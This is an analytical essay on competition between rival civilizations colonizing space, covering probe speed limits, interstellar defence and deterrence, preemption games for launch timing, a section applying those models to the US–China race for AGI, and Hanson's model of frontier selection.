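*3 stages of competition for the long term future* compares two rivals starting in the Solar System: an "interstellar conqueror", who sends a craft to build a Dyson swarm at Alpha Centauri, and a "Sun stealer", who builds one around the Sun first. It gives the advantage to the Sun stealer, who could send probes across the galaxy sooner and could also sabotage the conqueror. If the conqueror's craft relied on lasers at home for braking, the Sun stealer could block the beam and make the craft fly past its destination. According to the post, a first mover probably could not reach every star first if several groups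 controlled energy on the scale of a Dyson swarm.

### When both sides reach the speed ceiling

Sandberg points out that once both sides' probes have reached the limit set by dust, heat or engineering, neither has an advantage in speed.

In a race across one galaxy, two industrialized rivals would probably soon have enough energy to launch all their probes at top speed. Suppose each probe weighs one tonne, is a metre across and flies at its heat limit of about γ = 12. Sending one to each of the Milky Way's roughly 250 billion stars would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in a week. If a sixth of the sunlight collected became kinetic energy, a side with 80 per cent of a Dyson swarm could launch them all in about two months, and a side with 20 per cent would need about seven and a half months. The richer side would finish launching sooner, but its probes would fly no faster, and harvesting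 nearby stars would no longer add any speed.

The side with more resources can still send more probes. Sandberg compares these to lottery tickets, since each might arrive slightly sooner than the rival's or survive when the rival's is destroyed. Suppose the richer side sends eight probes to a system and the poorer side sends two, all equally fast, and each has a one-in-ten chance of surviving the trip. The richer side then has a 52 per cent chance of getting the system, and the poorer side has a 13 per cent chance. Otherwise, no probe arrives. Both sides can improve their chances by sending more probes, even when they expect to lose most of them, so in principle this could use up any amount of resources.

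Sandberg gives the chance of winning as R₁/R₂, but that can't be right as it stands, because two equal sides would each be certain to win. The usual rule in contest theory is R₁/(R₁ + R₂), which gives equal sides an even chance. In *Proportional resource allocation in dynamic n-player Blotto games*, Anbarci, Cingiz and Ismail (2020) studied players who compete under this rule for a series of prizes, seeing each result before the next contest starts. They found an equilibrium in which every player spends in proportion to the value of each prize, and no player can gain by changing plans alone. A system worth ten times as much as another would get ten times as many probes from both sides, and a side with a fifth of the combined resources would have a one-in-five chance everywhere.

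The poorer side's prospects therefore depend heavily on the kind of race. Here is what that side can expect when it has 20 per cent of the resources and there are many targets.

| Kind of race | Poorer side's expected share |
|---|---|
| Speed depends on resources, and the richer side can answer every launch | nothing |
| Speed depends on resources, and both sides choose their targets in secret | one eighth |
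| Both sides fly at the speed ceiling, and the number of probes sets the odds | one fifth |

At the ceiling, the poorer side no longer needs secrecy to get its share. It may still end up with the worse targets, since Sandberg expects the richer side to settle the safe ones and leave the risky ones to its rival. In Anbarci and colleagues' equilibrium, however, the poorer side does best by competing for every target in proportion to that target's value.

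The lottery rule also assumes that chance affects arrival times more than any difference in launch dates does. This is plausible for distant stars. At γ = 12, an accidental 1 per cent difference in the Lorentz factor changes the arrival time over 50,000 light-years by about three and a half years. On a flight to the nearest star, the same difference changes the arrival time by less than three hours, so a side that launched a day earlier would almost certainly win.

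## Whether the first to arrive can keep a star system

Hanson and Sandberg assume that the first to claim a star system can keep it. Whether they are right depends on how strong the settlers are when the next fleet arrives, and that changes enormously in the decades after they land.

### Taking a system and destroying one

If the holder of a system spends D on defending it, and A is the least an attacker could spend to capture it, the ratio k = A/D measures the defender's advantage. Defence is dominant when k is above 1, and offence when k is below 1. If k is 5, an attacker has to spend at least five times as much as the defender to capture the system. A has to include everything the attacker spends at home, because much of that spending never reaches the target.

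The ratio needed to destroy a system is separate and usually lower, because an attacker who only wants a rival gone doesn't have to land industry or hold anything afterwards. Wiblin, of 80,000 Hours, gives an extreme example in a talk based on an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. A civilization that had harnessed its whole galaxy might aim 10³⁵ watts of laser light at a planet in the next galaxy. By the talk's own figures, that would blow the Earth apart in about a millisecond, though Wiblin says a few microseconds. The attacker would own nothing there, and its nearest settlers might be 2.5 million light-years away.

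### How distance helps the defender

Moving an army between stars takes a great deal of mass and energy. By Sandberg's rocket equation, a probe that has to brake must weigh at launch at least γ(1 + v/c) times as much as its payload. Counting the launch energy as mass multiplies this ratio by γ again, giving 1/(1 − v/c). Even with perfect engines, each kilogram brought to rest at the target therefore takes 2 kilograms at home for a flight at 0.5c, 10 at 0.9c and 100 at 0.99c. The defender uses matter and starlight already in the system. If the two forces were equally good, kilogram for kilogram, transport alone would give the defender a k of 10 against a fleet that came at 0.9c. The attacker can save energy by flying slower, but that gives the defender longer to prepare.

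An attacker 100 light-years away also sees its target as it was a century ago. Its laser beam takes a century to arrive, and news of the result takes another century to return. The attacker can predict a star's position well enough to hit it after that long, but not the position of a habitat that keeps changing its orbit.

Solid projectiles can correct their aim on the way, but they are slower than light, so a defender who sees the launch has some warning. For a flight of 10 light-years at 0.99c, the warning is 37 days. Wiblin argues that the defender could then use lasers to blind the projectile's sensors and push it off course for far less energy than the launch took. A tiny push can be enough, because a projectile one light-year from an Earth-sized planet will miss it after gaining a sideways speed of about 20 centimetres per second, provided it can't steer back.

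An invasion fleet reveals itself when it brakes. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) reprints a passage from an essay in which Millidge points out that a decelerating ship has to aim its exhaust at the people it is attacking. Braking with a magnetic sail instead would heat the surrounding gas and make it glow. On trips between galaxies, braking burns could last for thousands of years.

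If a strike destroys nine-tenths of an industry that doubles every five years, the survivors can rebuild it in about 17 years, long before an attacker 100 light-years away could learn that the strike had hit.

### What an attacker can do about it

Much of this depends on the defender seeing the attack early. A launcher such as a coilgun produces no exhaust, so the defender might notice a projectile only when it was close. A projectile moving at 99% of the speed of light and first spotted at 100 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun would arrive about eight minutes later. Each kilogram would release as much energy as about 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb tested. An attacker could also time a fleet to arrive just behind the projectiles, before the defender had repaired anything.

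Attackers can also concentrate their forces. Suppose two sides hold 20 equal systems each, and k is 5. No system can conquer its neighbour alone. But if one side sends half the resources of all its systems against a single enemy system, it has ten times the defender's resources and wins. The enemy's other systems may be too far away to help, although they can strike back at the attacker's systems, which are now only half defended.

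Jordan Stone, who compared the "interstellar conqueror" with the "Sun stealer", guesses that k is about 5, and plausibly as high as 20, for two systems that each have a Dyson swarm. At a k of 5, a defender could hold off a neighbour's entire swarm with a fifth of its own and use the rest for something else. The figure is a personal judgement, not based on a calculation. Even if it is right, the advantage would protect a system only from rivals of roughly its own size.

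Wiblin is less confident about Dyson swarms, because anyone can predict the position of a swarm around a star and target it. In Wiblin's account, the safest civilization has drawn the hydrogen out of its stars and spread it among billions of habitats that move at random. The two views are easier to reconcile than they seem, because Stone considers an attacker with one star, while Wiblin considers an attacker with a whole galaxy, which can put hundreds of millions of times the Sun's output into one beam.

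### The scorched-earth threat

Sandberg treats claimed resources as safe because their owner can deter an invasion without being able to win a battle. A civilization that can convert matter into energy can threaten to dissipate everything it holds before an invader gets it. The invader would then have used resources to build a fleet and gained nothing, so invading would be irrational.

Say a system is worth V, the attack costs C, and the defender can destroy a fraction s of the system before losing it. Even a certain victory then pays only if

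(1 − s)V > C

If s is 1, no attack is worthwhile, however weak the defences are. But C is very small compared with the value of a star. By the formula above, a million-tonne fleet sent at 0.9c would use ten million tonnes of mass-energy, which the Sun radiates in a little over two seconds. An attacker could lose almost the whole prize and still gain more than it used, so the threat deters attack only if the destruction is nearly complete.

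A defender would find it hard to ruin a star system so thoroughly that an attacker gained little by taking it. A star like the Sun contains more than 99 per cent of its system's mass, and blowing up planets doesn't harm it. With a full Dyson swarm, a defender would need about a week to blow apart one planet the size of the Earth, and the attacker could still mine the rubble. A defender able to turn whole planets into light could do better, but a newly landed colony couldn't do this. The defender would also have to be willing to ruin its own home, though it might build machines in advance to do so automatically.

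Sandberg makes an exception for invaders who want something other than resources. This exception could matter in a race between rivals, because a side that mainly wants to stop its rival from growing may be content to see the system destroyed.

### The first years after landing

Stone divides a colony's life into stages. In the first, which might last about 20 years, the settlers have spacecraft and some industry but no protective debris clouds or other elaborate defences. Stone expects fights between spacecraft to strongly favour the attacker, and thinks the second arrival would probably be only a few years behind. The next stage is a primitive Dyson swarm, and the estimate of 5 applies from then on. At least a century later, the colony might begin to take its star apart and no longer depend on the system.

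Suppose a second fleet lands one year after the first with ten times its mass. Assume that each side's strength in the system is proportional to its mass there and that neither side has any other advantage, so k is 1. The result depends on the first colony's doubling time, which is how long its industry takes to double in size.

| Doubling time | First colony's growth in one year | Second fleet's strength relative to the first colony | Second fleet's share of the system if nobody fights |
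|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4,096 times | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| 3 months | 16 times | 0.6 | 38% |
| 6 months | 4 times | 2.5 | 71% |
| 1 year | 2 times | 5 | 83% |
| 5 years | 1.15 times | 8.7 | 90% |

The first colony has caught up with the second fleet if it doubles at least every 3.6 months. If it spends its first four months looking for ore and building a factory, it has to double at least every 2.4 months after that. The last column assumes that both colonies grow at the same rate until they run out of raw material. Their relative sizes therefore stay fixed, and a large second fleet can end up with most of the system without fighting.

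Stone's figure of 20 years gives a rough idea of which row is realistic. To grow from Armstrong and Sandberg's 500-tonne payload to the mass of Mercury, a colony must double about 59 times, or about once every four months for 20 years. At that rate, the first colony would be eight times its original size when the second fleet landed with ten times the original size. The fight would be close, and a slightly larger fleet or longer head start could decide it.

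The second fleet can also carry weapons in place of the factories the first had to bring, and it can send a few projectiles ahead that never brake. The settlers can respond by scattering and hiding their factories, though this would slow their growth somewhat. They would also see the fleet braking, but they may not yet have anything to fire at it.

### Torres and Ćirković on war in settled space

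The philosopher Torres argued in a 2018 article for Nautilus that colonizing space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. Settlers on different worlds would evolve and modify themselves into different species, with ideologies and perhaps languages that the others couldn't understand. Because they couldn't trust one another, each would arm itself for protection, and its neighbours would see the weapons as preparation for an attack. This spiral, which scholars of international relations call the security dilemma, can end in war even if everybody wants peace.

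Torres doubts that any government could keep the peace across space by force, as states do among their citizens on Earth. Sending a ship at a quarter of light speed to a planet 20 light-years away and hearing that it had arrived would take about a century. Deterrence would fail too, because with billions of possible culprits a victim couldn't tell whom to retaliate against. Since defences have often lagged behind weapons, a species that merely feared its neighbour might reasonably strike first.

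In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astrobiologist Ćirković (2019) rejects nearly every step of this argument. He argues that aggression and territoriality came from natural selection, and that beings that no longer reproduce or die as animals do would probably leave them behind. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks other causes of war would persist. He also argues that war between stars would be extremely difficult logistically, and that defenders would have an advantage of orders of magnitude in scouting, supply and concentrating their forces. Defenders could destroy everything in the system except the star, and attackers could find billions of undefended stars elsewhere. Ćirković allows an exception when one side has far better technology, but thinks this very unlikely between human factions.

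Ćirković also objects to the weapons in Torres's argument. Scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take tens of millions of years and more energy than 3,000 Suns would release if their mass were converted entirely into energy. He also argues that if diversity does lead to war, groups that differ just as much could fight far more easily on Earth.

Ćirković and Torres differ partly because they consider attackers with different motives. Ćirković's best argument is that an attacker seeking plunder has little reason to steal a star when others are free. Torres's attacker strikes out of fear, so neither free stars elsewhere nor a scorched-earth threat deters it. But if 20 light-years is too far for a police force, it is a serious obstacle for an army too. They disagree most about whether destroying a neighbour takes fewer resources than protecting oneself, which nobody has worked out in detail.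 Ćirković says that no serious strategic studies exist and asks readers to take his remarks with reservations.

For rivals from one planet, the most dangerous period would be the first few decades after landing. Much of Torres's case applies only long after that, once the settlers have become different species. With only two or three rivals, a victim would also have a good idea of who had attacked.

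### How possession changes the race

Suppose two fleets will both reach a star system worth V, and the first to arrive keeps it with probability q. Otherwise the second gets it. Ignoring losses from fighting, arriving first is worth (2q − 1)V more than arriving second. If q is 1, the difference is the system's whole value, and a lead of one day could settle who owns it for good. If q is 0.75, the difference is half the value, and if q is 0.5, arriving first brings no benefit. If q is below 0.5, it is better to arrive second and seize the factories that the first fleet has built.

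When defence is weak, total strength matters more than speed. If both sides travel at the maximum possible speed, the poorer side can expect to reach some systems first, but it would keep only those it could defend against stronger fleets. It might do better to settle and fortify a few systems close together than to claim as many as possible.

If colonies are vulnerable for about 20 years and hard to dislodge afterwards, whether the first to arrive can keep a star system depends on how far away it is. In the earlier example, the side at γ = 6 gained about 17 days per light-year on the side at γ = 3, so it would arrive 20 years ahead only at stars more than about 430 light-years away. At closer stars, the slower side could still arrive in time to contest the system. Arriving first therefore gives the least security at the nearest stars, which matter most to a side that wants to gather resources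 for longer flights. A one-year head start at equal speed remains one year at every star, so it would never cover the vulnerable period by itself.

Strong defence might also reduce competition after settlement. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, names it as one of three conditions that could free people from competitive pressure, along with world government and strong coordination among many parties. A community that nobody can conquer doesn't have to match its neighbours' efficiency to survive. But this security also makes each system more valuable to whoever gets it first, so competition would be fiercest before anyone had landed. Wiblin expects a brief land grab of a few million years to almost entirely determine who holds the universe's resources in the long run.

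## When to launch if a rival may launch first

A group with no rivals can delay its launch for as long as waiting benefits it. If a rival might take the star first, the group has a reason to leave earlier. Economists call this preemption and have studied it since the early 1980s, mostly in firms choosing when to adopt a new technology.

### Leaders, followers and undercutting

Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, considered two firms that can both adopt an invention that lowers their production costs. A firm may pay less for the invention the longer it waits, but a firm that adopts before its rival can take much of the rival's profit. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, explains that Reinganum's firms choose their adoption dates at the start and have to stick to them. One firm adopts earlier than the other and earns more.

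Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, let two firms change their plans at any moment, and the early firm's advantage disappeared. Let L(t) be the payoff to a firm that adopts first, in year t, and F(t) the payoff to the other firm, which then responds as well as it can. Suppose one firm plans to adopt on the date when L is highest. If L is greater than F on that date, the other firm would do better to adopt a day sooner. The first firm would then want to go a day before that, and the dates keep moving back until the earliest date T at which

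L(T) = F(T)

Before that date, a firm does better by following than by leading. Both firms end up with the same payoff, which economists call rent equalization. "Rent" is what remains of a prize after the costs of winning it. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, note that the leader in such a game enters much earlier than a monopolist would and loses all the rent from being first, a loss called rent dissipation.

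Fudenberg and Tirole found that the result holds for two firms but not, in general, for more. If going first brings only a small gain, two firms may instead wait and adopt together on a later date that suits them both.

There is some evidence that real firms behave this way. Hoppe cites Genesove's study of American daily newspapers in the 1960s, which found that a paper was less likely to install new offset presses if its only competitor had left the market. But going first is often a mistake. Hoppe also cites research on 50 markets, where latecomers did better on average than pioneers, and almost half of the pioneers failed.

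### A worked example

Suppose two groups want the same star system. It is worth 1 − 0.01t to a group that launches for it in year t, and the launch costs 2e^(−0.05t), which halves about every 14 years. Whoever launches first gets the system. The other group sees the launch, stays at home and gets nothing. The payoffs are therefore

L(t) = 1 − 0.01t − 2e^(−0.05t) and F(t) = 0

A sole claimant would wait until another year's delay cut the launch cost by no more than the 0.01 it took off the system's value. That happens in about year 46, when the system is worth 0.54 and the launch costs 0.20, so the claimant keeps 0.34.

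If one of two rivals plans to launch in year 46, the other has a reason to launch in year 45, which is almost as good a date. They keep undercutting each other until about year 18, when the launch costs as much as the system is worth, 0.82. One group gets the system, but neither is better off than if it had never taken part. The launch costs four times as much as the sole claimant's, although the probe is no faster and the system is no bigger.

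This outcome depends on the loser getting nothing. The follower might instead receive a fixed share of the system without having to launch, perhaps under a treaty.

| Follower's share | Year of launch | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 24 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 32 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 31% | 45 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

With a share of just over 31 per cent, the rivals launch in the same year as a sole claimant would, and together they keep the full 0.34. Above about 36 per cent, each side would rather the other paid for the launch, so the race becomes a waiting game, which can also waste value. The 50 per cent row assumes that one side eventually gives in and launches on its own best date.

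The effect of secrecy depends on what is secret. If neither side can see whether the other has launched, either may pay for a launch after the other has already won. A rival who guessed a side's launch date would launch just before it, so each side has to choose its date at random. In this example, the possible dates run from year 18 to year 80, and each side has an 18 per cent chance of never launching. Half the time, at least one side has launched by year 27. The first launch tends to come later than in the open race, but each side's expected gain is still zero because sometimes both pay for a launch.

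The outcome is better if each side can see launches but doubts whether it has a capable rival. If each puts the chance of a rival at one half, the launch dates range from year 25 to year 46, and a side that can launch expects to keep 0.17. *Potential Competition in Preemption Games* similarly finds that private information tends to reduce the waste when competitors enter the game at secret times and reveal themselves only by moving. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games*, find that secrecy makes firms slower to disclose new technology because they fear preemption less. Rivals from one planet would know about each other but might not know how close the other side was to being ready.

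If launches are public again but one side is richer, it might be able to launch for 10 per cent less. The poorer side can't break even before year 18, so the richer side can wait until just before then and still always get the system, keeping 0.08. If it can launch for half the cost, it keeps 0.41, compared with the 0.48 it would keep by waiting until year 32 with no rival. The poorer side gets nothing in either case, but its presence makes the richer side launch earlier.

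Even a tiny head start can make a rival drop out. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues modelled two firms whose chance of making a discovery grows with experience. If both would lose money by racing to the end, the firm that started slightly later drops out at once, because it knows it will always be behind. It may stay in the race if it has a way to jump ahead, such as a lucky preliminary discovery or a burst of research that the leader notices too late.

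### Uncertainty as a reason to wait

Preemption conflicts with a well-known result from real-options theory, that someone facing an irreversible investment under uncertainty should often wait, even if investing now looks profitable. Waiting may reveal that the investment is worthless, and investing now gives up the option to decide later, which has value of its own.

Suppose a launch costs 0.3 and the target is equally likely to be worth 1 or nothing. In ten years, telescopes will show which, but a good target will be worth only 0.9 by then. A group that launches now gains 0.2 on average. If it waits, it will launch only if the target is good, and will gain 0.3 on average. A group with no rivals should therefore wait, but if a rival is ready to launch today, a group that waits will lose the target.

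If the launch cost 0.6 instead, going now would lose 0.1 on average. Neither side would want to launch first, so both could safely wait for the telescopes. Uncertainty can therefore prevent a rush when launching blind would lose on average, but not when it would merely gain less than an informed launch.

Economic models also give mixed results. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) considers two firms that can invest in competing research projects with uncertain returns. In one equilibrium, competition makes one firm invest before the other, while in another, both wait longer than a single firm would. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* considers two firms that can invest repeatedly in a growing market. If demand is volatile enough, they invest together on the date that is best for society.

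### When faster probes are still to come

In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, adopting the technology gets cheaper with time, but the technology doesn't improve. *Better Late Than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) studies a product that gets better the longer a firm develops it. Sometimes the two firms still race, but in other cases one enters early with a poor product while the other keeps developing its product and enters later with a good one. The later firm then earns more, and neither loses anything through haste.

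Improvements in speed hurt early probes more than improvements in quality hurt early products. A firm that launches a poor product still has the market to itself until a rival arrives, but a probe overtaken by a faster one may get nothing.

This limits undercutting. On the illustrative speed curve used earlier, a probe to a star 100 light-years away arrives soonest if it leaves in year 31. A probe that leaves a year earlier arrives about six days after it, which is enough to lose the system if the first to arrive keeps it. A group that feared a rival would therefore have no reason to launch before year 31, as long as the rival could launch then.

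A sole claimant might have waited until year 60 for a cheaper launch and a better-tested probe, and arrived in year 178 instead of year 168. A claimant with a rival loses the 29 extra years of testing, cost-cutting and deliberation about what to send. It still has no reason to launch before the date that gives the earliest arrival, because a probe launched sooner would arrive later and lose the race.

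The limit is weaker when the rival isn't ready. If the rival couldn't launch until year 50, a probe that left as early as year 17 would still arrive first. There is no such limit for the nearest stars. On the same curve, a probe launched today would reach them soonest, so cost is the only reason to wait.

### When speed has reached its ceiling

Once both sides' probes fly directly at the same top speed, even a day's head start is permanent. Waiting may still make the launch cheaper or safer, but it no longer makes the probes arrive sooner. The rivals can therefore keep planning to launch just before each other until they reach the break-even date.

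The energy needed to launch might not hold the rivals back for long either. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a launch toward every reachable galaxy could take only hours of the Sun's output. The main benefit of waiting would then be a lower risk of sending a flawed design, such as one whose ability to copy itself is untested. The term 2e^(−0.05t) in the worked example can represent the expected loss from such flaws. A sole claimant would wait until that loss fell to 0.20, but two rivals would launch while it was still 0.82.

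Rapid progress makes this situation arrive sooner. If probes went from half the speed of light to nearly their maximum speed in a few years, the risk of being overtaken would keep the rivals from launching for only those few years.

Some published arguments overlook this change. Kennedy's wait calculation, which treats precise timing as protection against competitors, assumes that speed is still improving. Once it stops, the same calculation gives today as the date of earliest arrival. (Hanson's colonists also wait to launch until their growth slows, though for reasons that belong to a different model.)

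Sandberg suggests that rational rivals may wait until their technology is mature, after which the richer side wins by flying faster. That can't be right for the nearest stars, where waiting may not be worthwhile. The richer side also loses its speed advantage if both sides have reached the maximum speed by then. Sandberg says elsewhere in the same paper that launching first becomes more tempting at that point, but doesn't fully reconcile this with the suggestion that rivals may wait.

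Sandberg also suggests that the weaker side might launch early and in secret. Secrecy wouldn't help much for a distant target, because if the richer side later sent a faster probe to the same star, it would overtake the hidden one even if nobody knew about it. An early secret launch makes more sense for a nearby star, or for one the richer side doesn't plan to visit.

### The race to build AGI as a preemption game

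*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) applies this kind of model to the race between the United States and China for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. Tan tries to explain why both countries were speeding up even though real-options theory seems to recommend delay, since the technology is uncertain and a mistake could be catastrophic.

In Tan's model, whoever deploys AGI first pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each side D, whoever deployed it. The payoffs are

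L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

Setting L equal to F cancels the disaster term, so the race starts once V reaches I/[(1 − 2S)π], however large D is. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where each side deploys although it expects a loss. If I is 1, π is 0.8, D is 20 and the follower gets nothing, the region covers prizes from 1.25 to 6.25.

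A similar change makes the outcome in the star-system example much worse. Suppose half of the launch cost is instead a harm that both sides suffer in full whenever either launches. The leader's payoff stays the same, but the follower now loses e^(−0.05t). The two payoffs are equal in year 0, so the rivals launch immediately. Each ends up worse off than if nobody had launched, by 1, which is the whole initial value of the system.

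Tan argues that a limited disaster wouldn't slow the race by itself, because raising D, the size of the danger, changes both payoffs equally. It could even speed the race up, because a side that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's gains an extra D(π_self − π_rival) by going first, and that gain grows with D.

One of Tan's remedies is to make the leader privately liable for a disaster, for example by having it post collateral. Tan's formula for the smallest sufficient liability gives zero when the follower gets nothing. That can't be right, because the suicide region exists in that case without liability. Setting Tan's two thresholds equal gives a liability as large as D. No company or government could easily post that much if D includes human extinction.

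Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, racing for it risks war, loss of control and the end of liberal democracy. Two rival states would therefore both prefer mutual restraint to a race, and each would race only if it expected the other to. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other side will also hold back.

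The two models differ on what happens when one side holds back. In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys anyway, so holding back doesn't avoid the disaster. In Katzke and Futerman's, the rival may hold back too, and then the disaster is avoided. If deployment will never become safe enough to be worthwhile, restraint can last, because neither side has a launch date to beat. If the danger shrinks with time, as Tan assumes, each side can expect the other to deploy eventually, so each moves its own launch earlier to go first. In the star-system example with shared harm, launching doesn't become worthwhile until year 18, but the prospect of it is enough to bring the launch forward to year 0.

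The analogy with space holds best when probes have reached their top speed. Tan's game ends with the first deployment, so a better system can't displace the first one later. Tan defends this by assuming that AGI would improve itself and keep its owner ahead. If a follower could overtake the leader, going first would be worth less, as it is for slow probes.

A space probe that breaks down on the way hurts only the side that sent it, so the risk of breakdown does discourage haste. Tan's cancellation would apply only to a flaw that endangered everyone, such as seed probes that kept copying themselves after their makers lost control of them.

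Rivals can also divide a galaxy between them. At the launch rates estimated earlier, a side with half a Dyson swarm would need about three months to send a probe to every star in the Milky Way. If one of two such sides started a day early and the other responded by launching first to stars that the leader hadn't yet targeted, the follower would still reach more than 49 per cent of the galaxy's stars first. The gain from going a day early would then be small, and Fudenberg and Tirole's firms can wait and move together under that condition. But the follower would have to notice the launch quickly and have its own probes ready, because it would get nothing if it took three months to respond.

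## How selection shapes behaviour at the frontier: Hanson's model

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson argues that we can predict how colonists at the frontier will behave, even though a colonization wave could last hundreds of generations and nobody can say what colonists that far in the future will want. Whatever the first colonists value, the descendants of those who advance fastest will eventually have the frontier to themselves. We therefore only need to work out which behaviour makes a wave fastest.

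### What the model assumes

In Hanson's model, the first seed probe, or "seed", to land at an empty system gets it, because nobody enforces property rights there. Colonists differ in what they value, or their values change as they spread, and each colony can act as it likes. The wave of colonization lasts for many generations before it meets a wave from elsewhere. Technology has stopped improving, so no group can get ahead through a better design.

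The lack of property rights matters most. In a 1998 mailing-list reply, Hanson explained why such rights would be so hard to enforce. Colonists at the front already move at the highest speed anyone can sustain, so the resources needed to catch a group that has slipped ahead grow roughly exponentially with its lead. A large region that respected property rights internally would still risk falling behind its neighbours. Hanson added in 2000 that smarter or kinder colonists would have the same problem unless they could also commit to an agreement.

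Fixed technology is a reasonable assumption only for a colonization wave that is still spreading long after most scientific discoveries have been made. The assumption about values is harder to judge, because machines might copy their goals very precisely. For most of the paper, Hanson also treats all star systems as alike and the space between them as uniform.

### Growth at the stars and death between them

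A colony that stays at a system for s years builds up resources R(s), after paying for a launcher. Each seed costs C, so the colony can launch R/C of them. Most will die on the way, through internal faults or collisions. Let A(x) be the number that have to leave for one, on average, to survive a flight of x light-years. As long as the systems ahead are free, each colony then founds

G = R(s)/(C·A(x))

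new colonies. The time between generations is T = s + x/v, where v is the seeds' cruising speed and s includes the time they need to stop. The wave advances at x/T.

At the front of the wave, G has to equal 1. If it were lower, the colonies there would die out. Suppose it were 2, so that each colony founded two others. Some colonies could then launch a little earlier, with fewer seeds, or aim a little farther away and lose more of them, and still found more than one colony each. Their descendants would grow in number and pull ahead of the rest to become the new front. This would repeat until G fell to 1, leaving no surplus to trade for speed.

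So on average, only one of the seeds that a frontier colony launches survives to found another colony. Among the strategies that achieve this, the one with the largest x/T wins.

A round front needs slightly more survivors because its area keeps growing. With hops of 100 light-years, a front 1,000 light-years from home needs 1.21 surviving seeds per colony, but at 10,000 light-years it needs only 1.02.

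### A worked example

Suppose that a colony's resources, counted in seeds, grow as (s/100)¹⁰, with s in years. It can afford its first seed after a century, 1,024 seeds after two centuries and about a million after four. Suppose also that seeds are equally likely to die in every light-year and survive for 10 light-years on average, so that A = e^(x/10). These figures are only illustrative. Setting G equal to 1 gives

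x = 100 ln(s/100)

so the length of the stay determines how far the seeds can go. The table assumes a cruising speed of 0.9c.

| Stay | Seeds launched | Hop with one survivor | Time per generation | Speed of the wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 years | 58 | 41 light-years | 195 years | 0.21c |
| 200 years | 1,024 | 69 light-years | 277 years | 0.25c |
| 272 years | 22,000 | 100 light-years | 383 years | 0.26c |
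| 400 years | 1 million | 139 light-years | 554 years | 0.25c |
| 600 years | 60 million | 179 light-years | 799 years | 0.22c |

The best time for a colony to stay before launching its seeds is 272 years. It then launches about 22,000 seeds on a hop of 100 light-years, of which one survives, and the wave advances at 0.26c. Colonies that always left after 200 years would be only 4 per cent slower, but 10,000 light-years from home they would arrive about 1,700 years after those that stayed for 272.

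Changing the hop without changing the stay doesn't help either. If colonies stayed for 272 years but their seeds flew only 90 light-years, each colony would found 2.7 others, but the wave would advance at 0.24c. With hops of 110 light-years, the wave would advance at 0.28c, but each generation would be 37 per cent as large as the last, leaving one colony after ten generations for every 22,000 at the start.

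### Why toughness can matter more than speed

Hanson calls a seed's ability to survive the flight its "hardness". If the seeds in the example were twice as hard, they would survive 20 light-years on average, and only 148 would have to leave for one to survive a hop of 100 light-years. When the death rate per light-year is constant, doubling hardness reduces the number needed to its square root. A hop that requires a trillion plain seeds would therefore require only a million that are twice as hard, or a thousand that are four times as hard.

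If making seeds twice as hard took no extra resources, colonies would still stay for 272 years but would send their seeds 200 light-years, and the wave would speed up from 0.26c to 0.40c. Even if the stay and the hop don't change, a seed twice as hard is worth making if it takes up to 148 times the resources of a plain one. If colonies adjust both, it can take up to 1,024 times the resources before the wave becomes slower than it was with plain seeds.

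Extra speed helps much less. In the example, a colony spends 71 per cent of each generation at its star, so raising the cruising speed from 0.9c to 0.99c makes the wave less than 3 per cent faster, while the kinetic energy rises by a factor of 4.7. If a seed required only that energy, the wave would slow to 0.24c, because colonies would have to stay longer to gather the energy for their launches. The best cruising speed would then be about 0.82c, or lower if faster seeds died sooner. A contest for the highest Lorentz factor therefore makes sense between probes that fly directly to distant targets, but much less sense in a wave that stops every 100 light-years.

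### Waiting until growth slows

Hanson shows that when the death rate is constant, colonists at the front don't launch until their local growth has begun to slow. The distance seeds can cover depends on the logarithm of their number, so the fastest wave comes from colonies that maximize their average growth rate between landing and launch. That average rises as long as the current growth rate is above it, so a colony should launch when its growth rate has fallen to the average. In the example, this happens after 272 years, when both rates are 3.7 per cent a year.

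Hanson's model might help predict when colonists would leave the Solar System, because economic growth has sped up over human history. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) estimates that the human population doubled every 250,000 years before farming and every thousand years after it, and that the economy has doubled every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Colonists who already behaved like those at the frontier would not leave in earnest until growth had started to slow.

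The first colonists may not behave that way. The result applies to people who care whether their descendants keep up with the wave many generations later. A group that mainly wants the nearest stars may still have to launch early to reach them before a rival, even if its economy is growing faster every year.

### Behind the front

Small variations in launch dates and flight times make most lines of colonists fall behind eventually, so followers settle most of the volume. A follower's seeds may reach systems that others have already taken. If Q is the chance that a seed lands at a free system, each colony founds GQ others. Colonists then choose the strategy that gives their descendants the best combination of numbers and closeness to the front.

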